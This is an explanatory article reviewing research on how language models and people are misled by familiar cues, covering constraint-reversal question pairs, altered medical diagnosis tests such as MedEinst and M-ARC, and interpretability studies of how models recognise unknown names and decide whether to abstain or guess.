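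These errors were consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually made the constrained choice in both versions of 19 pairs, and it did not usually miss the constraint in any pair. Questions of the car-wash type were still the hardest when the constraint applied. GPT-5.4 answered only 47% of them correctly, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

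Selectivity treats the two errors as equally bad, but their consequences often differ. Someone who drives home with a lamp wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. The "right" answer without a constraint is also only what most raters preferred. A model that often over-applies constraints therefore doesn't necessarily give harmful advice, but its good scores on ordinary questions come partly from a general tendency toward cautious answers. The human scores are also slightly inflated, because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the test.

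### Prompts that seem to help

Several researchers have tried to fix the car-wash error with better instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version with a distance of 100 metres, running each prompt 20 times. The model never answered correctly without extra instructions. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy to 30%. Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%, probably because the model had to state the goal before it chose.

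The improvement didn't carry over well to longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score in 100 trials with the same framework, but only 0% to 30% when the framework was part of a long prompt written for a real product. Both studies used only a question in which driving is right, so a model could have answered correctly because it noticed the constraint or because it had become more inclined to recommend driving.

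Li and colleagues tested this on their pairs. One of their prompts told the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. On the earlier 500-prompt test, this instruction had raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the pairs, it hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied, but the model applied the constraint about five percentage points more often when it was absent, and its selectivity fell by 0.04.

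It isn't clear why the two tests gave conflicting results. On the 500 prompts, GPT-5.4 improved both with and without the constraint, so a stronger preference for caution can't explain that gain. The tests differed in format and scoring, and GPT-5.4 had less room to improve on the pairs. Llama 4 Scout's overall gain was more obviously misleading, because its score on all 500 prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8% while its score on those with a hidden constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

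Of the 12 combinations of three prompts and four models, only DeepSeek R1 with the prompt to break the goal into steps showed a statistically significant gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, and some, such as DeepSeek R1, already reasoned before answering, so this isn't a clean comparison of fast and slow answering.

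*BrainBench* (Yuzhe Tang, 2026) compared reasoning settings directly, but without pairs. It tested eight models on 100 short brainteasers, including several of the car-wash type. Extended reasoning raised the overall accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points each. Extra time doesn't help much if a model spends it reasoning about the wrong cue. Extended reasoning lowered accuracy on some types of question, but those results are very uncertain because each type had only five questions.

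### Whether models know the constraint but don't use it

Almost any language model can explain that a car wash needs a car, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for these errors. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the internal activity of two open models whether such a constraint applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would give 50%. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with the model's choice (0.13 and 0.22).

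The researchers then tried to make the models use the information. They ran a prompt that stated the constraint outright, copied the model's internal activity at the last token, and inserted it while the model processed the ordinary question. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600. The insertion had little effect on questions without the constraint, so it didn't simply make the model more cautious. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed almost nothing.

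These results fit the idea that a model can represent a constraint without using it, but they don't establish it. The scenarios came from the 500-prompt test, in which the versions with and without a constraint often differed in several words, so a probe could score well by detecting those words. The copying experiment avoids some of this problem, but it worked in only one of the two models. It also shows that Qwen3-14B can use a stated constraint, which is easier than inferring one.

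Li, Krishnan and Padman also reported that every prompt they tried made models much worse at recognising when no constraint applied, lowering accuracy by roughly 40 points on average, but this now looks doubtful. In the later study of 100 pairs, the three main prompts changed the rate of over-applied constraints by at most five points. The August study used a language model to grade the answers, and such graders can be very unreliable. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which constraint a scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions without that constraint.

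Models' written answers also provide some evidence. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, with added numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that another model had already failed on. Some answers pointed out the problem but carried out the request anyway. When the researchers returned to those cases and asked only about the underlying fact, each of the four models they tested answered more than 90% correctly.

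The models clearly had the knowledge in those cases, but they had already shown it in their first answers. The test is less informative about answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up 29% to 60% of the total, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues also found that telling models to check whether a task was possible helped a lot. However, every request in the test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly.

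### People make many of the same mistakes

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people and 46 language models on 433 short two-choice questions about everyday cause and effect. In one question, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The stove is a misleading cue because it doesn't heat soup that is on the table. Most people and models got this question wrong, though they had no trouble when the soup was on the stove.

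People averaged 71%, which is less than halfway from the chance baseline of 50% to a perfect score. Gemma-4-31b, the most accurate open model, did about as well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, so some frontier models were clearly better than the participants. (DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its score doesn't measure fast answering.)

Small changes in wording affected people's answers a great deal. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of participants correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People also did somewhat better on compass directions when a question mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a nearby object such as a painting, although turning around doesn't change whether either is to the north.

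The models did poorly on many of the questions that people found hard. Gemma-4-12b, whose answers were most like people's, averaged only 61%, but its results across question types correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. The correlation was only 0.40 when a single irrelevant word changed.

Careless guessing doesn't explain the human errors, because people in a second group who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when they saw it later, and some wrote justifications for their answers. But not every error is a failure of reasoning. People who read that Ali has stew and that Ali turns on the stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. When more than 99% of people give the same "wrong" answer, they have probably understood the story differently from the researchers.

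### Is it "mere" pattern matching?

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the likeness in the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. They changed each question in two ways. One changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain, and left the answer the same. The other changed the relation, such as replacing "north" with "south", and reversed the answer. They then copied each head's activity from a changed question into the original to see which kind of change the head responded to more.

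The researchers then switched off attention heads in Gemma-4-12b. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant details quickly made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off those most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. The researchers found the same pattern across 15 models and concluded that the models resemble people because the models match patterns in the content of a question.

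This is good evidence that the content-sensitive heads matter, but their role may be less specific than it suggests. They tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt all the later ones. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, so the comparison doesn't rule this out. The experiment also can't show that people use the same mechanism, since models learn from text people wrote and could pick up the same habits in another way.

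Critics often cite errors like these as proof that language models merely match patterns and don't reason. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that by that standard, most of their participants weren't reasoning either. They argue that pattern matching suits everyday life because details that look irrelevant often do matter. Stew usually needs a stove and coffee often doesn't, so a person who uses that knowledge will be right more often than the test suggests.

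The argument gives us less reason to call pattern completion "mere", but the errors can still do harm. A model that advises millions of people to walk to the car wash is wrong, even if more than a quarter of people would say the same. Calling a system a pattern completer also doesn't help us predict how well it will do. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people and less like them, and nobody knows whether they represent the situations more abstractly or have learned better patterns. People can also notice a mistake when they stop to think, but a choice between two buttons hardly tests that ability.

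## Medical cases altered so that the usual diagnosis is wrong

Doctors spend years learning which findings go with which diseases, and the habit serves them well with most patients. But when a cue is misleading, a habit formed on earlier problems can bring a familiar solution to mind so readily that it blocks a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect.

Textbooks and exam questions tend to present a disease through its clearest signs, so they teach strong links between signs and diagnoses. Rare diseases, and unusual cases of common ones, may lack those signs or come with signs that usually point to a different disease. A model could therefore do very well on exams and still misdiagnose these patients.

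### Questions written to defeat habit

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The questions contain familiar patterns that lead to a wrong option. In one, a lethargic patient takes two drugs that prevent clotting, which in an exam usually means a bleed in the brain. But this patient has "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the whole brain is missing. GPT-4o recommended reversing the drugs in case of a bleed, while the correct answer was to find out more about the patient's history. In another question, a man on a space station has low blood pressure and appears to be asleep. GPT-4o chose a drug to raise his blood pressure instead of trying to wake him.

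Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, and several others were near or below the chance baseline of 20%. The prompts asked for written reasoning, so the models made these errors while answering slowly.

The gap between the physicians and the best model is 16 points, with a standard error of roughly seven, so it is probably real but could be quite small. M-ARC has no ordinary versions of its questions, so we can't tell how much the unusual details lowered anyone's score. Some of the details are so strange that they test how people read a riddle more than how they treat an unusual patient. For example, a patient with no brain can't be lethargic in any normal sense. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

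M-ARC's results on confidence matter more in practice. Kim and colleagues asked the models each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. Even the best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were worse. Getting the same answer several times is therefore weaker evidence that it is right than a doctor might assume.

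### Taking away the right answer

In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a much simpler change, replacing the correct option in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then checked that the new option was the only correct one, which left 68 questions, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A model that works out the correct answer and finds it missing should choose the new option, while one that looks for the most familiar match will choose a wrong one.

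The study tested six models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and asked all of them to write out their reasoning (PC Med Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*). Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong (9%), ChatGPT 18 (26%) and Llama 26 (38%). These figures may count only the extra mistakes caused by altering the questions, in which case the total error rates would be higher.

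The models differed a great deal, and DeepSeek coped fairly well. The other models' errors may not all come from pattern matching. Choosing "none of the other answers" requires enough confidence to reject every other option, and a model with unreliable knowledge may pick the most plausible one instead. Models may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely right in exams. Adding this option to questions where it is wrong would help separate these explanations.

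### One changed line in a patient's history

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test, built from 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Like the couch-and-lamp questions, the two cases in each pair are nearly identical but have different right answers. One pair describes a 22-year-old man who smokes and has sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, his heart is racing, his blood oxygen is low and a relative has had a collapsed lung.

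- In the control case, the man has had a collapsed lung before. The correct diagnosis is another one.
- In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs.

Everything else is identical, including the relative with the collapsed lung. Chen and colleagues' example model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

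The changed line clearly makes an embolism more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a doctor would want a scan before deciding. Chen and colleagues had four physicians review 1,500 of the pairs, and the physicians found 96.1% valid. But they didn't have to diagnose the cases themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

The main measure is the bias trap rate. It counts only the pairs in which a model got the control case right, and gives the share of those in which it repeated the same diagnosis for the trap case:

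bias trap rate = (control right, same diagnosis given for the trap) / (control right).

This restriction makes sense because a model that can't diagnose the ordinary case has no correct pattern to misapply to the altered one. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53.6% of the control cases right and had a bias trap rate of 60.9%, so it fell into the trap in about a third of all pairs.

### Whether stronger models are easier to trap

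Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more easily trapped because they have learned the usual patterns too well. They call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the control cases, but both had bias trap rates above 50%.

A model that has got the control case right can repeat the old diagnosis on the altered case, give the correct new one, or give some other wrong diagnosis. The bias trap rate measures only the first outcome, but we can work out the rates of the other two from the published scores.

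| Model | Control cases right | Of those, repeated the old diagnosis | Gave the correct new one | Gave another wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

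GPT-5 fell into the trap more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3-32B, but it was just as likely to get the trap case right, because the other two made more mistakes of other kinds. Lingshu-7B had the lowest bias trap rate of the 15 language models, but this was mainly because its errors were so scattered and does not show that it was robust.

Each model's rate also comes from a different set of pairs, about 2,900 for GPT-5 and about 800 for Lingshu-7B, and the additional pairs may well be harder. A fairer comparison would use only the pairs whose control case every model got right.

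Even on Chen and colleagues' own measure, higher accuracy is only weakly associated with being trapped more often. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy on control cases and the bias trap rate is 0.49, and it drops to 0.26 without the two models that got less than 15% of the control cases right. Chen and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to trap than most, but there is little evidence that more capable models are easier to trap in general.

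The low scores are still a concern, because no model in the table solved even a third of the trap cases whose control it had answered correctly. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In just over a third of the GPT-5 errors that the researchers analysed, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding. In the rest, GPT-5 mentioned the finding but either explained it away or didn't follow it up.

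The scores on control cases are less worrying than they look, because Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which the source database put the correct diagnosis and its closest rival within half a percentage point of each other in probability. If those probabilities were accurate, even a perfect diagnostician would get only about half of the control cases right.

### Checking the evidence separately

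The selection of trap cases suggests that models could improve their answers by checking possible diagnoses, since checking a diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) accepted the new diagnosis when asked to check it. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini therefore accepted it in every pair, though both often failed to come up with it themselves.

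Chen and colleagues' remedy, ECR-Agent, separates the two jobs. It runs on Qwen3-32B and works roughly as follows:

1. The model proposes five possible diagnoses.
2. Separately, it lists the patient's findings as present, absent or not mentioned, without trying to explain them.
3. It searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the five diagnoses.
4. For each diagnosis, it asks what the patient should have if that diagnosis were true, and looks for those findings in the case.
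5. Each diagnosis gains points for findings that match, and loses points for findings that conflict or are missing.
6. The model makes a final choice using the points, its first impression and similar cases from memory.

The memory comes from 853 training cases, on which GPT-5 corrected the agent's mistakes.

| | Control cases right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
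| With evidence checking | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% |
| With evidence checking and memory | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

Among pairs where the model diagnosed the control correctly, evidence checking raised the share of trap cases it got right from 29% to 36%. Adding the memory left this share at 35%, so the memory improved ordinary diagnosis without making the model better at detecting the decisive detail. The memory also gave the agent practice on the same database, and the other models had no such practice. In three-quarters of the pairs, the full system still got at least one case wrong.

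The agent could also reason poorly and still reach the right answer. In the chest-pain case, it wrongly treated the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. It also counted the absence of a scan as evidence against a collapsed lung but not against an embolism, although there was no scan of any kind in the record.

Having several copies of a model debate the diagnosis didn't work as well. Two such systems, also built on Qwen3-32B, got about 30% of the control cases right, compared with 40% for the model alone, and their bias trap rates were only slightly lower. If all the copies have learned the same misleading cue, they are likely to give the same wrong answer.

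### When the system can order tests

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science with much better results. Its MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who had access to reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8% (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*).

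*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version worked. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to give a diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the file lacks a test result, this second model makes up a result that fits the case. MAI-DxO itself is a single language model that plays five doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another argues against the top diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.

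This panel accounts for only part of the result in Science. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with just a short prompt, and the panel added about four points while cutting the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case (UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*). The panel raised GPT-5.5's score more, from 72% to almost 87%, but made little difference to either model on the emergency cases (Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*).

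The chance to gather evidence probably explains much of the contrast with MedEinst. In the chest-pain case, a model must choose between two diagnoses using one line of the patient's history. MAI-DxO could order a scan, which could reveal a collapsed lung or a clot even if its first guess was wrong. A 2026 study of 21 models also suggests that complete information matters a lot. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant facts, but did poorly at the earlier step of listing possible diagnoses (Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*).

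Being able to order tests doesn't prevent fixation, however. One of Nori and colleagues' cases was a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, fixated on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and other tests, at a total cost of $3,431, and still got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO's list of possible causes included poisons available in the hospital from the start, which led to a question about hand sanitiser and the right diagnosis for $795.

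The New England Journal cases are difficult, and many are rare, but nobody edited them to make most of the evidence point to the wrong disease. All the patients were ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. The physicians in the Science study were generalists working alone, whereas in practice specialists or teams would usually handle such cases.

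OpenAI's o1 scored well below the physicians on M-ARC's altered cases, but a model from the same series matched and often outperformed doctors on real cases from a Boston emergency department (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)). How much the Einstellung effect matters for patients therefore depends on how often real cases resemble the altered ones, which none of these studies measured. Microsoft plans a trial at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

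## Questions about people and facts the model has not learned

In the medical tests, the models often failed to choose a diagnosis that they could recognise as correct. Other questions require a fact that a model has never learned, such as which sport an obscure person plays, and reasoning cannot produce it. The best response is then to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the question on. To abstain at the right moment, a fast system has to detect that its cues are missing. A Hopfield network cannot do this, because it settles on some pattern however weak the cue is.

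A language model that only continues text may guess when it lacks a fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format. The model had no information about anyone of that name, and it continued with "pickleball". Such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport, so naming one is a reasonable prediction. Asked the same thing in chat format, the model apologised and declined to answer. Developers train chat models to decline when they lack the information, and two research teams have looked for the mechanism inside the models.

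### How a model registers an unknown name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Only a few features are active on any input, and people can often tell what a feature responds to.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a person or thing as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active for one group but not the other, and found some that separated the groups for all four kinds of subject. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active for the film "12 Angry Men" and another for the invented "20 Angry Men". The same two features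 distinguished the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine". The features were clearest in the middle layers, so the information about whether a name was known was present well before the model produced an answer.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect the answer by changing the features' strength while a chat model read 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but gave false details once this feature was strengthened.

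The features also affect how the model looks up facts. Some attention heads copy facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous.

These experiments show that the features can control refusals, but the changes the researchers made were about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point. The effects were also weaker in the two larger models. The smaller Gemma model's answers did not reliably reflect what it had registered. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

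A model can recognise a name and still be unable to answer a question about it. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature would be stronger for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes it useful for detecting errors, but far too weak to catch all of them.

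### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey and colleagues traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the model whose parts are easier to interpret and used it to map which features strengthen or weaken others. They tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the chat model a question. A second group, for unknown names, is active by default when a name appears and strengthens the refusal. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan played, features connected with him activate a "known answer" group, which suppresses both defaults, and the model answers "basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know, both defaults stay active and the model declines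 to answer.

Changing the features mostly had the effects that this account predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply instead of naming a sport. But strengthening the "unknown name" features alone didn't make it decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very large to work. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

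The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team.

Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy question, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer that question too. Karpathy's name was therefore a misleading cue, because familiar names usually go with facts the model can recall, and so they switch off the refusal even when the particular fact is missing. The model then has to give some answer, and a famous paper in the right field is a plausible one.

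This is one example in one model from 2024, and the researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the interventions provide evidence for this explanation, and its agreement with the Gemma and Llama results suggests that other models use something similar.

### Drift toward an average answer

When an input has no familiar cue to the answer, a network's output often moves toward the single answer that would have been best if the network could not see the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues call this answer the optimal constant solution in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023).

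Suppose a network learns to classify photos, of which 50% show dogs, 30% cats and 20% birds. If it had to give the same probabilities for every photo, it would minimise its usual training loss by giving 50%, 30% and 20%. In a simplified version of such a network, the probability of each animal is proportional to

(its share of the training photos) × exp(evidence for it in the photo).

If a clear photo of a cat supplies evidence of 5 for "cat" and none for the others, the three numbers are 0.5 for dog, 0.3 × e⁵ ≈ 44.5 for cat and 0.2 for bird. The network therefore gives "cat" a probability of 44.5/45.2, or about 98%. If an unusual photo produces less evidence, the probabilities move back toward the training shares:

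| Evidence for "cat" | Dog | Cat | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 2.5 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

When the evidence is 0.5, "dog" is already slightly ahead. A program that reports only the most likely animal will therefore label a strange enough cat a dog, without showing that "cat" was almost as likely.

Kang and colleagues found this drift in eight datasets of images and text. They used convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, for the images and a small transformer for the text. For example, they trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on sketches and other artistic renderings. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate, simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions tended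 to be to the constant solution.

The explanation seems to be that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals. Each layer of a trained network responds mainly to combinations of features that occurred in training. An unfamiliar input matches these less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the constants that every layer adds come to dominate the output. In the networks the researchers examined, these constants alone gave an output close to the optimal constant solution. The researchers also prove a version of this shrinking for a simplified class of deep networks.

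The researchers also trained networks to estimate a quantity and give a margin of uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, the stated uncertainty grew, as the constant solution predicts, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller.

Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift, such as adversarial inputs (inputs altered deliberately to fool a network), and they can't yet say exactly when to expect the drift. Their explanation also suggests that it won't protect a system from misleading cues. If an altered medical case contains most of the signs of a common disease, the signal for that disease will be strong and the output will stay far from the average.

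### Making the default answer a cautious one

Because the constant solution depends on the training objective, developers can choose an objective that makes this solution cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that scores a system 1 point for naming the right class, -4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

One network was trained to predict the points for each possible action: 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class would be right a tenth of the time and earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. The constant solution, which ignores the input, is therefore to predict −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts toward it will abstain. An ordinary classifier drifts toward the class frequencies and has no option to abstain.

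On four image datasets, the two systems scored similarly on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the points-predicting system abstained more often and scored higher than the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. But the ordinary classifier may also have had most of the information needed to decide when to abstain. If its probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 80%. Simply abstaining below 80% might have closed much of the gap. The researchers applied a rule like this only in an idealised system that they had adjusted using the unfamiliar test images, and that system scored higher than the other two.

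Kang, Wallace and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). After its main training on text, a language model is usually fine-tuned on a smaller set of questions and answers. If some of the questions are about facts the model hasn't learned, it can't easily connect those questions with their answers, but it can still learn what kind of answer they tend to have. The researchers expected the model to give that kind of answer to other questions it can't answer.

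Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A, B, C and D. For the first model, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

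The researchers then trained a model on trivia questions without answer options, replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers attached to questions at random, gave the reply about equally often whether or not the question was familiar. So to teach a model when to abstain, a developer has to attach the refusals to questions that this particular model can't answer, and those differ from one model to the next.

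Rewards similarly affect whether a model guesses on unfamiliar questions. When a model earned 2 points for a correct choice and lost 3 for a wrong one, a random choice among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points. The model learned to guess when abstaining scored −3, since guessing was then the better policy, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

Developers often use a second model to assign the rewards, and it can be wrong about unfamiliar facts too. If it tends to rate unfamiliar claims as true, it will reward the first model for inventing them. Kang and colleagues trained reward models that avoided overrating unfamiliar claims. Models trained with these rewards wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than models trained with standard reward models.

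### New objects with familiar parts

Some systems use a separate score to decide whether an input is new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the usual test of such scores. Researchers train a classifier on a fixed set of categories, then show it equal numbers of items from those categories and from new ones. A good score is higher for familiar items than for new ones. One common score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any category.

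In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer (2022) argue that scores of this type work because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other when a new object has familiar parts or when a familiar object appears beside a new one in the same picture.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cars, dogs and birds by three features each, and the features for a car are wheels, headlights and a windscreen. Each feature it finds adds 2 to that category's score, and the probability of a category is proportional to the exponential of its score. An ordinary car scores 6 for "car" and 0 for the others, so the probability of "car" is e⁶/(e⁶ + 2), or 99.5%. A detector flags anything whose highest probability is below 90%.

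| Picture | Car features found | Highest probability | Flagged as new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 3 | 99.5% | No |
| Jellyfish | 0 | 33% | Yes |
| Tractor pulling a plough | 3 | 99.5% | No |
| Car mostly hidden by a hedge | 1 | 79% | Yes |

The detector correctly flags the jellyfish, which has no familiar features. It misses the tractor because the classifier has no feature for ploughs, so the plough doesn't change any score. It also flags the hidden car, although cars are familiar, because the hedge covers two of its features. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, since the detector scores the tractor as more familiar than the hidden car.

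If Dietterich and Guyer are right, we would expect the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues measured. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal mechanism also fits their account. Its "unknown name" features are active by default and switch off when the model recognises the name, although they seem to respond to something new. Like the tractor, the question about Karpathy combined a familiar part with something the model hadn't learned.

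However, a familiarity detector can sometimes catch a new combination of familiar parts. Gemma's "unknown" feature was active for "Turquoise Submarine", even though turquoise is an ordinary colour and "Yellow Submarine" is a famous song. The model had probably learned the song's title as a whole, so the wrong colour prevented a match. Likewise, a classifier with a feature for the whole shape of a car might detect that a tractor doesn't fit. How well a familiarity detector works therefore depends on whether the system has learned features for whole objects or only for their parts.

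### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often language models guess when they should abstain. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks each model 3,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health, business and software. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

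In other words, the rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed. (Some wrong answers may come from false facts that the model learned, but the test can't separate these from guesses.)

The rates differ widely between models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. On the current version of the test, which dates from October and leaves out questions that had become too easy, the rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These models could reason before they answered, so the figures don't show how often they would guess if they had to answer at once.

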